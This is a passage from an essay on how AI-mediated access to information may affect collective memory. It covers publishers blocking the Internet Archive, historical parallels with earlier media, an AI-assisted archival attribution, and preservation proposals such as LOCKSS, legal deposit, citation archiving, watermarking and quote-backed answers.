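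The publishers have a reasonable case. They sell subscriptions, and some of them are suing AI companies or selling them licences. Subscriptions and licences aren't worth much if the same articles are free elsewhere. MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard* quotes a statement the *Times* gave Nieman Lab, which said the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access" to the newspaper's work, including to AI companies. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* quotes Robert Hahn of the *Guardian*, who worried that AI businesses could use the Internet Archive's API to "suck out the IP". He considered the Wayback Machine itself less risky.

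The Archive replies that it is "collateral damage" in a dispute between other parties. It limits how fast anyone can download pages, watches for automated copying, and allows use of its collections only for research and scholarship. On its help page, it calls the publishers' concerns unfounded because none of them could show Nieman Lab that an AI company had taken their articles from the Wayback Machine.

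Publishers have some reason to fear that others are copying their recent articles from the Internet Archive. In 2023, the *Washington Post* found the Archive's Wayback Machine among the 200 most heavily represented sites in C4, a collection of web text that Google built and used to train language models. The same year, somebody using rented Amazon servers requested the Archive's scanned texts so fast that its website went down. Neither incident proves that anyone has taken recent news articles this way, but publishers would have trouble producing evidence even if the copying were common, because they can't see who visits the Archive.

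Blocking the Internet Archive may not protect publishers much, because AI companies can also find copied articles on other websites. Journalists lose access too. B.J. Mendelson, who edits the newsletter *The Monroe Gazette* in a part of New York State with few surviving newspapers, told other journalists in a petition that he relies heavily on old articles from outlets that have closed. Mark Graham, who runs the Archive's Wayback Machine, recalls a senior researcher at the *Times* telling him that staff had found material there that they couldn't find in the paper's own archives.

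Publishers can save their own work, and the large ones do. But local papers close or change owners, and a new owner may not pay to keep an old website running. A publisher's own archive is also a poor check on the publisher. Fortune (2026) points out that an independent copy can show when an outlet has revised a story after publication. Existing copies can also disappear from view. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the Wayback Machine now excludes web addresses at the *Des Moines Register*, a USA Today Co. paper that dates from the nineteenth century.

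More than 200 journalists have signed a statement in support of the Archive, and in June 2026 it was promoting an open letter that asks publishers to let it back in. The Archive says it is talking to many of them. In October, the *Times*, the news agency AFP and *The Economist* were among more than 40 new members of SPUR, a coalition that is setting standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). If AI companies did pay, publishers might have less reason to worry about them getting articles through the Archive. But lifting a block would let the Archive save only what was still online. If a local paper published a story in March 2026 and deleted it in August, a crawler let back in after that would find nothing to copy.

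## Do the past cases support conclusions about AI?

Libraries once threw out newspapers because they had them on film, and news sites now shut out the Internet Archive because they fear AI companies. Such resemblances are easy to collect, but they don't by themselves tell us what AI will do to collective memory. Set out as an argument, the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past changes of medium lost or distorted records, and historians can say how.
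2. Those losses depended on conditions, such as expensive copying, a preference for the shorter version or one dominant supplier, and not on the medium itself.
3. AI mediation meets the same conditions.
4. We should therefore expect similar losses, unless something prevents them.

The earlier changes did lose records, but one objection is that the list of cases is one-sided because it comes from looking for losses. The same changes also multiplied copies and readers. Erasmus's Greek New Testament had a patched-up ending, but the press produced far more copies of it than scribes could have written in the same time. In 1450, a list of only the likely losses would have looked like a good reason to reject printing altogether.

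### Two early warnings about new media

Plato wrote the *Phaedrus* around 370 BCE, about four centuries after Greeks began to use an alphabet. In it, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who trust writing will stop exercising their memories, and that those who read widely without a teacher will only seem wise. He calls writing "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding" in the Perseus Digital Library's translation. Socrates adds that readers who question a text only get the same words back, and that a text reaches people who misunderstand it, without its author there to defend it.

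Thamus was partly right about memory, since few people today could do what Rwanda's ritual specialists did. But people lose that skill when they stop practising it, and they can keep practising after they learn to read. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tested Vai people in Liberia, some of whom had learned to read Arabic by studying the Qur'an. These readers did better than others at recalling a list that grew by one word at a time, which is close to how pupils memorize scripture. Thamus also considered only what one person can remember, but writing lets a group keep far more than its members can remember.

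Socrates was right that readers lose context when the author is absent, as the readers of dictated epics did. His complaint that a text always gives the same answer is harder to agree with now, because this fixity let Waddington catch ChatGPT's false denial about Goebbels's diary. A chatbot answers follow-up questions, but the author is still absent, and the second answer may contradict the first.

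Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, wrote *De laude scriptorum* ("In Praise of Scribes") in 1492 and had it printed two years later. According to Brann's *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, he thought the press was on balance a divinely inspired aid. But he told his monks to go on copying by hand. One of his reasons, quoted on the reference website History of Information, was that writing on parchment would last a thousand years and a paper book two hundred at most.

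Trithemius was comparing materials, not ways of writing. Needham (2015) points out that Gutenberg and other early printers in Mainz chose deliberately between paper and vellum, a fine parchment, and printed Latin schoolbooks on vellum. Scribes also used paper, which the French national library (BnF) says made possible the rapid growth of manuscript production in the fifteenth century. Trithemius was also wrong about how long paper would last. Gutenberg's workshop printed roughly 135 copies of its Bible on paper and 45 on vellum, and about a quarter of each still exist.

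His better argument was that presses would never print every book worth keeping, so monks should copy the rest. Scribes kept copying Icelandic and Irish stories by hand, which suggests he was right to warn that printing would leave some works out.

Both warnings described a real way of losing something but were poor guides to the overall effect. We can't tell from two famous examples how often such warnings come true. But the examples suggest reading the first premise narrowly, as a claim about what was lost rather than about whether people ended up worse off.

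### Does a medium have effects of its own?

The comparison would fail if societies used each medium so differently that nothing carried over from one case to the next. The anthropologists Ruth Finnegan and Brian Street both denied that a medium has uniform effects, arguing against scholars such as Goody and Watt, who had credited literacy with broad effects on how people think.

In *Oral Poetry* (1977), Finnegan gathered examples that don't fit any single type of oral culture. Neither Somali poets nor the Yugoslav singers Lord studied depended on writing. The Yugoslav singers composed as they sang, but Somali poets might spend days on a poem before anyone heard it, and reciters then tried to repeat it word for word.

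Street's *Literacy in Theory and Practice* (1984) criticized what he called the "autonomous" model, in which literacy has the same consequences everywhere. In the 1970s he had done fieldwork in an Iranian village where some men had learned to read at a religious school. When the fruit trade with the cities grew, they adapted this skill to write bills, label boxes and keep accounts, though the school hadn't taught them commerce. How they used reading depended on the opportunities they had.

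These examples show that writing doesn't always have the same effect. This is consistent with the second premise, which already attributes losses to conditions. But Finnegan and Street raise the question of whether expensive copying or a dominant supplier means the same thing in different societies. The earlier cases allow two rough checks.

One approach is to compare the same medium under different conditions. UCLA course material on book history dates the oldest complete printed text to China in 868 and describes a large commercial book trade there by the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In China, printing helped banned books escape the Qianlong emperor's censors, whereas in Europe it helped Erasmus's text overshadow its rivals. The comparison isn't perfect, because carved blocks and movable type are different techniques.

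The other check is to compare cases in which nearly everyone came to depend on one version, but the medium differed. Uthman's text of the Qur'an spread through handwritten copies and a ruler's order, Erasmus's New Testament spread through printing and a low price, and American newspapers spread through prints of the same microfilm. In each case, the version's faults became hard to detect. Having a single supplier therefore seems to matter more than how the copies were made, though a few hand-picked cases can establish only a tendency.

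Provenance may be an exception. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) separate structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. They count identical copies as a structural consequence of printing, though Johns, who stressed how much early printed copies varied, would object. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent because it also depended on translators and sympathetic princes.

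Qadri and colleagues then compare a language model with an index. A library catalogue points readers to a book they can consult, whereas a language model has blended its sources before it produces any answer. They therefore class the loss of provenance as structural, and they argue that retrieval only partly repairs it, because the model still rewrites what it fetches.

Qadri and colleagues are right about what a model learns in training. But readers may not have to lose sight of the source, since a company could build a system that finds passages and displays them unchanged. Qadri and colleagues suggest something close to this, a model that only queries and summarizes fixed databases that people can audit. They also accept that the line between structural and contingent is disputable, because developers could publish their training data or invest more in tracing answers. So the second premise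 holds for selection, displacement and homogenization, but some loss of provenance does come from the medium itself. In that respect AI is worse than its predecessors, since readers of Justin at least knew that he was shortening Trogus.

### An unread diary from 1808

Optimists reject the third premise. They think AI mediation doesn't repeat the old conditions, because AI also makes originals easier to find and read.

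The best recent example comes from Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada. In 2022 he came across an anonymous sketchbook at Yale that records a journey from Montreal to Lake Superior and back in 1808. It has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings or watercolours, and only three of the pictures are dated. He spent many hours trying to identify the artist and failed. He later gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, expecting it to be impossible, and the model named an artist in 22 minutes (Humphries, 2026, *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*).

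Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes the evidence:

1. The diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, mentions that the Viscount of Chabot left for the interior on 6 June 1808. Chabot was a French aristocrat who had served in the British army, and his route fitted the dates in the sketchbook.
2. A footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis by Juliette Reboul mentions a diary that Chabot kept on the journey. Copies existed on microfilm, including at Cleveland State University in Ohio.
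3. The model recommended examining this diary, and Humphries ordered reproductions.
4. The handwriting matched the captions. On 18 June, Chabot wrote that he had reached Fort St. Joseph and "made a sketch", and he described the view that appears in the book.

The diary is about 162 pages long and describes the fur trade in detail, so it is a valuable find in itself. Humphries also had the model check an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's account book. The model used the ledger's sums to find misread figures and corrected them against 353 page images within hours.

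Humphries had thought it unlikely that a person could repeat what the model did with the sketchbook, but two people already had. After the post appeared, Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park in Ontario, wrote to him. Humphries (2026) explains in *The Implications of Fast History* that Zettek and his colleague Shawn Patterson had identified Chabot two years earlier while preparing an exhibition. Zettek had later found the diary too, but they had not published any of this. Humphries had unknowingly helped start their investigation by sending a picture of the fort to Parks Canada in January 2023.

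The curators reached the attribution without the model, which makes it more secure. This also shows that people could do what the model did, though much more slowly. Their discovery was missing from the searchable record because, like many sources, it was in a museum and nobody had put it online. If Zettek hadn't seen the post, later accounts would probably have credited the model with being first.

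Setsuko's diary was offline too, and two chatbots invented its contents. But Chabot's diary had left a trace online, in Reboul's footnote, and the model was working for a historian who would send for the evidence. Another model, Fable 5.2, also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but didn't find the diary, so someone with only that answer would have had the right name without proof.

This success shows that AI can lead people to originals they would otherwise have missed, but one case, reported by the person who chose the problem, can't show how often such searches fail. Even so, more people may not read originals, because AI saves time on summaries as well. Suppose that reading a set of letters used to take ten hours and reading a historian's summary took one. If AI cuts the letters to an hour and the summary to a minute, the letters take 60 times as long as the summary instead of ten times.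 Historians may read many more letters while everyone else reads fewer. So far the measurements cover only everyone else, and they show people clicking less.

### A past that nobody remembered

Andrew Hoskins, the media scholar who thinks digital records have ended collective memory as such, has the opposite objection to the comparison. People usually forget something because they never took it in or because they can no longer recall it. Hoskins argues that generative AI instead combines scattered traces of people's lives into a past that nobody experienced. If he is right, comparing AI with storage understates the change, because an archive can lose records but can't create them.

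One of his examples comes from Hiroshima. In 2022 the Japanese broadcaster NHK recorded Yoshiko Kajimoto, who was 14 when the atomic bomb fell, answering 900 questions. Museum visitors choose from 99 of them and hear her recorded answer. A generative version could answer any question in her voice, including ones she was never asked, and visitors might not be able to tell which sentences were hers.

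People invented false histories long before computers, as the forged charter at Breamore and the added kings of the Gold Coast show. But a forger had something to gain, and people with a rival claim had a reason to check. Gemini's false account of Setsuko served no one's interest and appeared only because somebody asked a question, which makes such inventions harder to anticipate.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) offers a view that fits the historical comparison better. It groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, explains that ideas always pass between minds in some outward form, such as speech or a diagram, and that a cultural technology changes how they pass.

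These technologies work by leaving things out. The price of bread sums up a harvest, a bakery's rent and thousands of people's appetites in one number, and nobody can recover those details from the price. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries *lossy* and say that models produce lossy versions of the text they were trained on. A summary can also hide what matters most. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the growing dangers in the housing market.

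Someone can benefit from what a summary leaves out. Farrell and Shalizi give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago in *AI as social technology* (2026). Grain dealers sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators could then mix good wheat with poor until the blend barely qualified for a better grade, and they kept the difference. Farmers knew they were losing money but had trouble explaining how. An AI answer similarly blends careful and careless sources into prose of the same quality, and a publisher of poor history gains more from that than an archive does.

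The false diary fits both accounts. The chatbot had apparently never had Setsuko's diary, so what it produced was closer to a lossy version of popular writing about Saipan. But a reader who believed it would still remember a woman who never existed, as Hoskins fears. The comparison to storage is therefore incomplete, and the list of expected harms should include additions to the record as well as losses from it.

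Models can also produce valuable new material. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) sets the argument of Farrell and colleagues beside research by Brinkmann and others on how machines create new cultural traits. Its main example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. Playing a new move is enough to test it, but a new claim about 1808 has to be checked against a historical source, as Astra's attribution could be checked against a diary.

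Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems were very far from the human ability to form a picture of the world and revise it as evidence comes in. The sketchbook test also counts against this claim, because Astra formed a hypothesis, looked for evidence and identified a document that could test it. But their comparison of AI with print and markets doesn't depend on the claim, since a model can be an agent and still change how millions of people learn about the past.

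### How much speed and concentration matter

AI mediation meets the three conditions in the second premise to different degrees:

| Condition | In past cases | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying is expensive | Most records were never copied | Mostly not met for digital text, but still met for paper that nobody has scanned |
| People prefer the shorter version | Epitomes reduced demand for long works | Met: people open fewer pages when an AI answer appears |
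| One supplier dominates | One edition or one film served nearly everyone | Partly met: there are a few large companies, with similar training text |

The third premise therefore holds best for displacement. It is weakest for the outright destruction of works, because a digital file costs almost nothing to duplicate and AI companies cannot order people to burn rival versions, as Uthman did. Most losses are likely to come from what Aleida Assmann called neglect. Neglected works can still be destroyed if nobody will pay to keep them.

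The speed of AI adoption makes these losses harder to correct. Weekly use of AI for information more than tripled in two years in the Reuters Institute's surveys. Print spread over decades, so people had time to develop safeguards. Farrell and colleagues list editors, peer review and libel law among these safeguards, and stress that such institutions took sustained effort to build.

Producing a claim has also become much faster than checking it. At 22 minutes each, one copy of a model could produce about 65 attributions a day, but Humphries had to order reproductions and compare handwriting before he could trust one. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026) calls this the "verification bottleneck". Corrections can also be faster. Some chatbots stopped making false claims within days of Full Fact's articles, whereas "book of life" stayed in English Bibles for centuries.

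People are more likely to all miss the same event if they rely on a single AI system. Suppose any one system has a 10% chance of leaving a certain massacre out of its answers. On average, 10% of readers will miss it whether people use one system or ten. But with one system, there is a 10% chance that everyone misses it. With ten independent systems, that chance is one in ten billion, and readers who compare answers will probably notice the omission. For ten real systems, the chance is somewhere between these two figures, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

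This could change. Farrell and Shalizi expect a less centralized economy if small, cheap models can do much of what large ones do. That would help collective memory only if the small models were trained on different material, since otherwise they would share the same gaps.

The past cases support a weaker version of the argument. They give reason to expect displacement, weaker provenance and less variety, and invention is an additional risk for which they are only a partial precedent. They don't show how large these effects will be. About a third of the medieval romances seem to have disappeared, but that figure depends on how many copies scribes made and how many of them people later cut up or burned, so we can't use it to estimate what share of the past will drop out of AI answers.

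## Proposals for preserving the original record

Librarians, archivists and engineers can act even though nobody can yet measure how much AI mediation will damage collective memory. They already know several ways in which records go missing, and they have proposed remedies for most of them. Some of these remedies have worked for decades, while others are still only recommendations.

### Keeping paper after scanning

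American libraries discarded newspapers partly because each could assume that another was keeping them. Under *shared print* agreements, libraries instead compare catalogues and promise in writing to keep particular volumes for a set period, so that others can safely discard theirs. Members of HathiTrust, a partnership of libraries with a large collection of scanned books, have promised to keep millions of printed volumes for 25 years.

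Roger Schonfeld and Ross Housewright argued in *What to Withdraw* (2009) that libraries should decide how long to keep paper copies of scanned journals based on why anyone would need them again. One common reason is to replace a bad scan. For well-scanned journals that are mostly text, they thought libraries should keep some paper copies for at least 20 years to give readers time to find scanning errors.

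Paul Courant and Matthew Nielsen estimated that keeping a book costs $4.26 a year on a campus library's open shelves and $0.86 in a high-density warehouse (*On the Cost of Keeping a Book*, 2010). At the warehouse rate, keeping ten copies of each of a million titles would cost about $8.6 million a year, shared among many libraries.

These agreements suit books and newspapers, which exist in many copies. They don't help with original wills, because only one archive holds each will. When the 25 years run out, the next librarians will face the same decision with the same shortage of space.

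### Copies that check one another

Digital copies are cheap enough to keep in many places, but somebody has to notice when one goes bad. LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is free software from Stanford University Libraries that does this without a central master copy. Each library runs its own computer, called a box. CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications that uses the system, describes the procedure:

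1. A box picks one of its collections at random, such as a year of a journal.
2. It invites a random sample of the other boxes to vote on that collection and sends each a new random number.
3. Each voter adds a random number of its own, combines both numbers with the contents of every file, and computes a hash of each result. It returns the list of hashes.
4. The first box makes the same calculation on its own files and compares the results.
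5. If one of its files is missing or disagrees with the consensus, it requests a new copy from a box that agreed.
6. It checks the new copy against the consensus before accepting it.

A box has to read the whole file again for every vote, because the random numbers stop it from passing the test with a hash it saved years ago.

To see why the repairs matter, suppose that any copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage every 100 days. Over a century, an unchecked copy has about a 31% chance of damage, and if five libraries each keep one, the chance that all five are damaged is about 1 in 370. If the libraries compare and repair their copies every 100 days, all five would have to be damaged within the same 100 days. The chance of that in a century is less than one in a trillion.

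That tiny figure depends on the copies failing independently, and the history of microfilm shows that they may not. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* warns that every copy is at risk if one organization or one group of staff controls them all, so no member of a LOCKSS network controls the rest. But the boxes run the same program, so a serious bug could affect every one.

CLOCKSS had 12 boxes in about 2014, and they held a poll to check each box's copy of a collection roughly every 100 days. In a 59-day sample of more than 40,000 completed polls, the overwhelming majority showed complete agreement. The exceptions probably came from boxes that were still collecting files. This is good evidence that the comparison works in daily use, but it gives little indication of how the network would cope with widespread damage. In a demonstration for auditors, the engineers damaged a file on one box in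 a small test network, and that box fetched a good copy within seconds of the poll.

Smaller institutions can share the cost. The library cooperative MetaArchive stores each collection on five members' machines, and LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that such arrangements are increasingly common. But LOCKSS can prove only that copies match, so it can't correct an error that was in all of them from the start. And if nobody keeps software that opens the files, readers will struggle to read them, as users of the BBC's Domesday discs did.

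### Legal deposit for websites

LOCKSS collects a publication only with the publisher's permission, whereas *legal deposit* is compulsory. English law has required publishers to give copies of their books to certain libraries since 1662, and since 2013 the six deposit libraries of the UK and Ireland have also been entitled to electronic publications, including websites. The UK Web Archive had grown to 500 terabytes by 2017, according to *Legal Deposit Web Archives and the Digital Humanities* (2018).

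The law protects publishers by restricting how people can read electronic legal deposit material. The British Library's *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026) explains that people can read it only on the premises of legal deposit libraries, and can't download it, copy and paste from it or photograph the screen. *User access* adds that only one person in each library can read a given work at a time. With these limits, a newspaper is unlikely to lose many subscribers.

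Many researchers find the rules frustrating. Historians who want to count words across a million pages need the data itself, which a screen in a reading room doesn't give them. Gooding, Terras and Berube (2019) argued in *Towards User-Centric Evaluation of UK Non-Print Legal Deposit* that the debate had paid too little attention to how people use the collections. A government review published the same year called for a consultation on wider access to the web archive, according to the publishers' association ALPSP (2019). The rule about premises was still in force in 2026.

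In October 2023, a cyber-attack on the British Library took the UK Web Archive offline. *The UK Web Archive* (Bingham, 2026) describes how curators kept collecting websites with crawlers on rented Amazon servers and hoped to restore access by mid-2026. In April 2026, the library still listed the archive as unavailable. The pages had survived, but the public could not read them there for at least two and a half years.

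In the United States, the Library of Congress collects websites but has no equivalent legal duty to do so. Preservation therefore depends heavily on the Internet Archive and on whether publishers let it copy their sites.

### Letting preservation crawlers in

Publishers who block the Internet Archive mostly want to stop AI companies, so one proposal is to let sites refuse AI training without refusing preservation. The robots.txt file is a poor tool for this. CADE's *IETF tackles AI scraping with new standards* points out that obeying it is voluntary, and that a site can't use it to allow search indexing but forbid training on the same pages.

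The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a vocabulary that websites could use to state how their pages may be used. A site could permit copying but state that nobody may train a model on the copy. An archive could keep that statement with the saved page, where later users would see it. In April 2026 the group was still arguing over how to define "search" and "training", according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026).

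Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, opposes adding AI terms to robots.txt. In a message headed *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, he wrote that this would turn the file into "a tool for monetizing the internet" and invite governments to make its entries legally binding. An archive that copied a page against a publisher's stated wishes might then break the law.

Preference signals also can't restrain companies that ignore them, which are the companies publishers fear. The Archive therefore limits access itself. In a panel discussion, Mark Graham, the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026), said that it generally offers no bulk downloads and that, at the request of the *New York Times* and others, it had switched off a feature that lists every saved address on a site. The *Times* still blocks the Archive despite these limits.

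Delayed access might satisfy more publishers. A preservation crawler would copy an article on the day it appeared, and the archive would open the copy later or show it only on its premises. According to *For Researchers*, the Library of Congress already withholds everything in its web archive for a year. If an owner hasn't given permission for wider display, people outside the library may see only a catalogue record and a thumbnail of the page. British regulations let a publisher ask for a delay of up to three years if earlier access would unreasonably harm its interests.

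Delaying access to archived copies would not remove every commercial objection, because publishers sell their old articles too. Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance, who took part in the Archive's panel, recalled a large newspaper that charged six figures for access to its data. Delayed access would also help historians more than fact-checkers. Kendra Albert, a media lawyer on the panel, described a bot that compares *Times* headlines when they first appear with the same headlines 20 minutes later. A copy that becomes available after a year can't be used for that, or for checking what a chatbot said about yesterday's news.

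Other news organizations want their work archived. The Archive gives more than 300 local American newsrooms free help with preserving their work, nearly as many as Deck and Tameez found restricting the Archive. Albert also warned that blocking reputable archives sends people to less reputable ones. One such site, which many people use to get around paywalls, allegedly made its visitors' browsers flood a critic's website with traffic.

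### Copies made for a citation

An author can save the page a footnote cites, even if nobody archives the rest of the site. Perma.cc, a service that the Harvard Law School Library runs with other libraries, saves a copy of the page when the author pastes in its address, then returns a permanent link for the footnote. Academic institutions and courts can use it for free, and other organizations pay.

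Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig set out the need to preserve the original record in 2013. More than 70% of the web links they examined in the *Harvard Law Review* and other journals, and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions, no longer led to the cited material. Pages that remain online can also change. In *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), Shawn Jones and colleagues compared cited pages with copies from around the date of citation and found that about three in four had changed.

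Links of this kind can work on a large scale. The Archive saves pages that Wikipedia's editors cite and has replaced more than 30 million broken links in articles with links to saved copies. Hundreds of times a year, its staff also provide sworn statements about saved pages for court cases.

Citation copies protect only pages that someone chose to cite. They would not have saved the article that a local paper deleted before anyone noticed its importance. However, they suit AI answers well, because the system already has a record of the pages it fetched.

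### Keeping human and machine text apart

Some people want to set aside text from before late 2022 so that model output doesn't re-enter the record as evidence. The programmer John Graham-Cumming lists such collections on a website named after low-background steel, which some scientific instruments need because it was made before nuclear tests spread radioactive particles through the air. Robyn Speer, who maintained wordfreq, a database of word frequencies in many languages, stopped updating it in 2024 because machine-written pages had made the web an unreliable sample of human writing.

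Storing an old collection costs little compared with making one. The experiments on model collapse support keeping old text, but not relying on it alone.

Excluding everything written after the cut-off would lose much human writing. If 35% of new English pages are machine-written, as Dolezal and colleagues estimated, a rule that rejects all new pages discards nearly two human-written pages for every machine-written one. It would leave out people's own accounts of the years since 2022 and corrections to older history. Groups that came online late would lose the most, since they had written little on the web before the cut-off.

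The date of a web page can also mislead. If an archive puts Chabot's diary online in 2027, the page will be new but the text will date from 1808. Collectors should therefore go by when a text was written, not when a crawler found it. They could accept later writing if it comes with evidence of its origin, such as a court's own transcript, an interview kept with its recording, or a photographed letter.

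Labels on synthetic text would make this sorting easier. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark such text in a form that software can detect. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described one way to do it in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023):

1. Before the model picks each token, software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half.
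2. It makes the green tokens slightly more probable.
3. A detector with the same key repeats the divisions and counts the green tokens.

About 100 tokens in an ordinary 200-token text should be green, and fewer than one in a hundred million such texts would have 140 or more by chance. Google tested its own watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and users rated the marked answers about as highly as unmarked ones.

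People can remove a watermark from AI-written text by having another model rewrite it, or avoid one by running an open model that never adds it. Short or predictable passages also leave little room for a watermark. The AI Act separately requires that readers be told about AI-written text on public matters, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. So a missing label, like a missing content credential on a photograph, doesn't prove where the work came from.

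### AI systems that lead back to sources

Better archives won't help people who read only an AI's answer, so some proposals concern the answer. In *The Library's New Entryway* (2025), Dan Cohen, a historian who directs a university library, argues for a search page that combines a traditional index with a language model. The model would help people express what they want, and the index would direct them to actual books and articles.

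A system can also quote before it paraphrases. In *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (2022), Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to give a passage from a web page with each answer. The software forced each quotation to match the page exactly. Human judges found 80% of the answers to factual search questions plausible and supported. When the model declined to answer the third of questions for which its confidence was lowest, the figure for the rest rose to 90%. Menick and colleagues also warned that a claim supported by a quotation can still be false.

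Other design ideas have less direct evidence:

| Proposal | Evidence so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Quote before paraphrasing | GopherCite's exact quotations | Whether readers then open the source |
| State gaps | Better accuracy when GopherCite declined to answer | Whether it works for missing archival records |
| Read whole documents before concluding | Fewer overstated conclusions from two research agents | Effects on historical questions |
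| Search more varied sources | More varied answers where search results were more varied | Whether deliberately adding variety has this effect |
| Link to fixed copies | Millions of repaired links on Wikipedia | Effects in AI answers |

Quotations might even reduce the number of people who open a source, since the best passage would already be on the screen. Developers could measure this by showing different versions to randomly chosen users. Each feature also has a drawback. Reading whole documents takes more computing, a system that often declines to answer may lose users, and quoting long passages exactly requires publishers' consent.

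In August 2026, Cohen announced in *Humane Ingenuity* a five-year, $5 million grant for HathiTrust to build AI services for books, with Northeastern University's library and Authors Alliance as partners. The grant pays for libraries to try some of these ideas, but it's too early for results.

### Saving the AI system as well

If people learn about the past from AI answers, later historians will want to know what those answers contained. In September 2026, Cohen argued that libraries would have to save not only finished articles but also the conversation with the model, the model's name, and its instruction files. These are mostly small text files. He proposed an AI agent called the Librarian to gather them into a package for the university's archive. Claude Science already saves results with the code, a description of the work and the conversation that produced them.

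Cohen doubts that this will be enough. The same query can bring back different articles each time, and several agents may work at once for hours. He doesn't expect emulation or conversion to new formats to work for huge models that companies keep changing and don't release. Within five years, it might be impossible to rebuild a scholar's set of AI tools. Saving more would mean intruding further into researchers' work.

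Scheinfeldt (2026), in *On Phantom Limbs, New and Old*, replied a day later that scholarship has always had unrecorded steps. Published work left out the wives, students and technicians who helped produce it. In the 1840s, James Joule measured how much heat mechanical work produces, but others could not repeat his experiments because they lacked manual skills he had learned as a brewer. Scheinfeldt agrees that AI makes the problem worse and that scholars need new conventions, but considers the change one of degree and writes that a retired model is "no more inaccessible than a dead scientist."

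Scheinfeldt is right that a full record was never available, but the comparison with a dead scientist misses an advantage of saved models. Nobody can ask Joule to repeat his experiment, whereas a historian with a working copy of an old model could ask it the same question a thousand times and see how often each answer came up. That would reveal more about what the public was reading than one saved conversation would. For answers based on retrieval, the historian would also need the pages that the search returned.

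AI models are easier to store than to run. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so 250 of them would fit in the space the UK Web Archive occupied in 2017. Running them takes expensive hardware and compatible software. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment is useful, but it doesn't give historians access, and it could end with the company. Libraries can already keep copies of open models.

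A cheaper plan would be to save answers instead of models. Each month, a national library could ask the main AI systems the same few hundred questions about history, repeating each question several times, and keep the replies with the date, model version and cited pages. Full Fact's daily tests show that a small charity can do this.

### Where the proposals conflict

Preserving more can harm living people. In 2014, the EU's highest court ruled on the case of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard whose name still brought up 1998 newspaper notices about his debts in Google searches. Google had to remove the links from searches for his name, but the newspaper could keep the notices online. This compromise fits Assmann's distinction between archive and canon, since the record survived but fewer people would come across it. An AI system that searches whole archives could undo that protection by assembling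 a stranger's biography on request. Saved conversations are even more sensitive, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds when a US court ordered it in 2025 to keep users' deleted chats as possible evidence in the *Times*'s lawsuit.

Copyright law can take account of why someone makes a copy, but Albert pointed out that American rules against scraping mostly don't. They depend on whether someone got around a barrier, and archives use much the same tools as AI companies. Congress has made an exception for news before. Vanderbilt University began recording the evening television news in 1968, and CBS sued it in 1973. The Copyright Act of 1976 then allowed libraries to record news broadcasts, and the case ended. A similar clause for news websites would help archives, though publishers could object that nobody in 1976 was using the recordings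 to train a competitor.

Some communities don't want everyone to see their records. The Warumungu people of central Australia worked with the scholar Kimberly Christen on Mukurtu, an archive system that lets a community decide who may see each item. The community can restrict a recording to women, for example, or block access to a photograph after the person in it has died. Such rules are hard to apply when many libraries hold independent copies, because every library would have to make each change. The rules also can't remove a recording from a model that has already learned from it. Communities also disagree internally about who should decide, and a restriction that protects a ceremony could also hide an embarrassing document.

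All of this costs money, and the people who benefit most may not be born yet. AI companies are an obvious source of funding, since their products depend on what archives keep. Microsoft and OpenAI have paid for a Harvard project that released nearly a million scanned public-domain books in 2025. Such grants give readers and models access to more originals, but they also give the companies influence over which records are chosen. A funder that wants training text will usually prefer large collections of out-of-copyright books to a single family's diary, so libraries would still need other money for records like Setsuko's.
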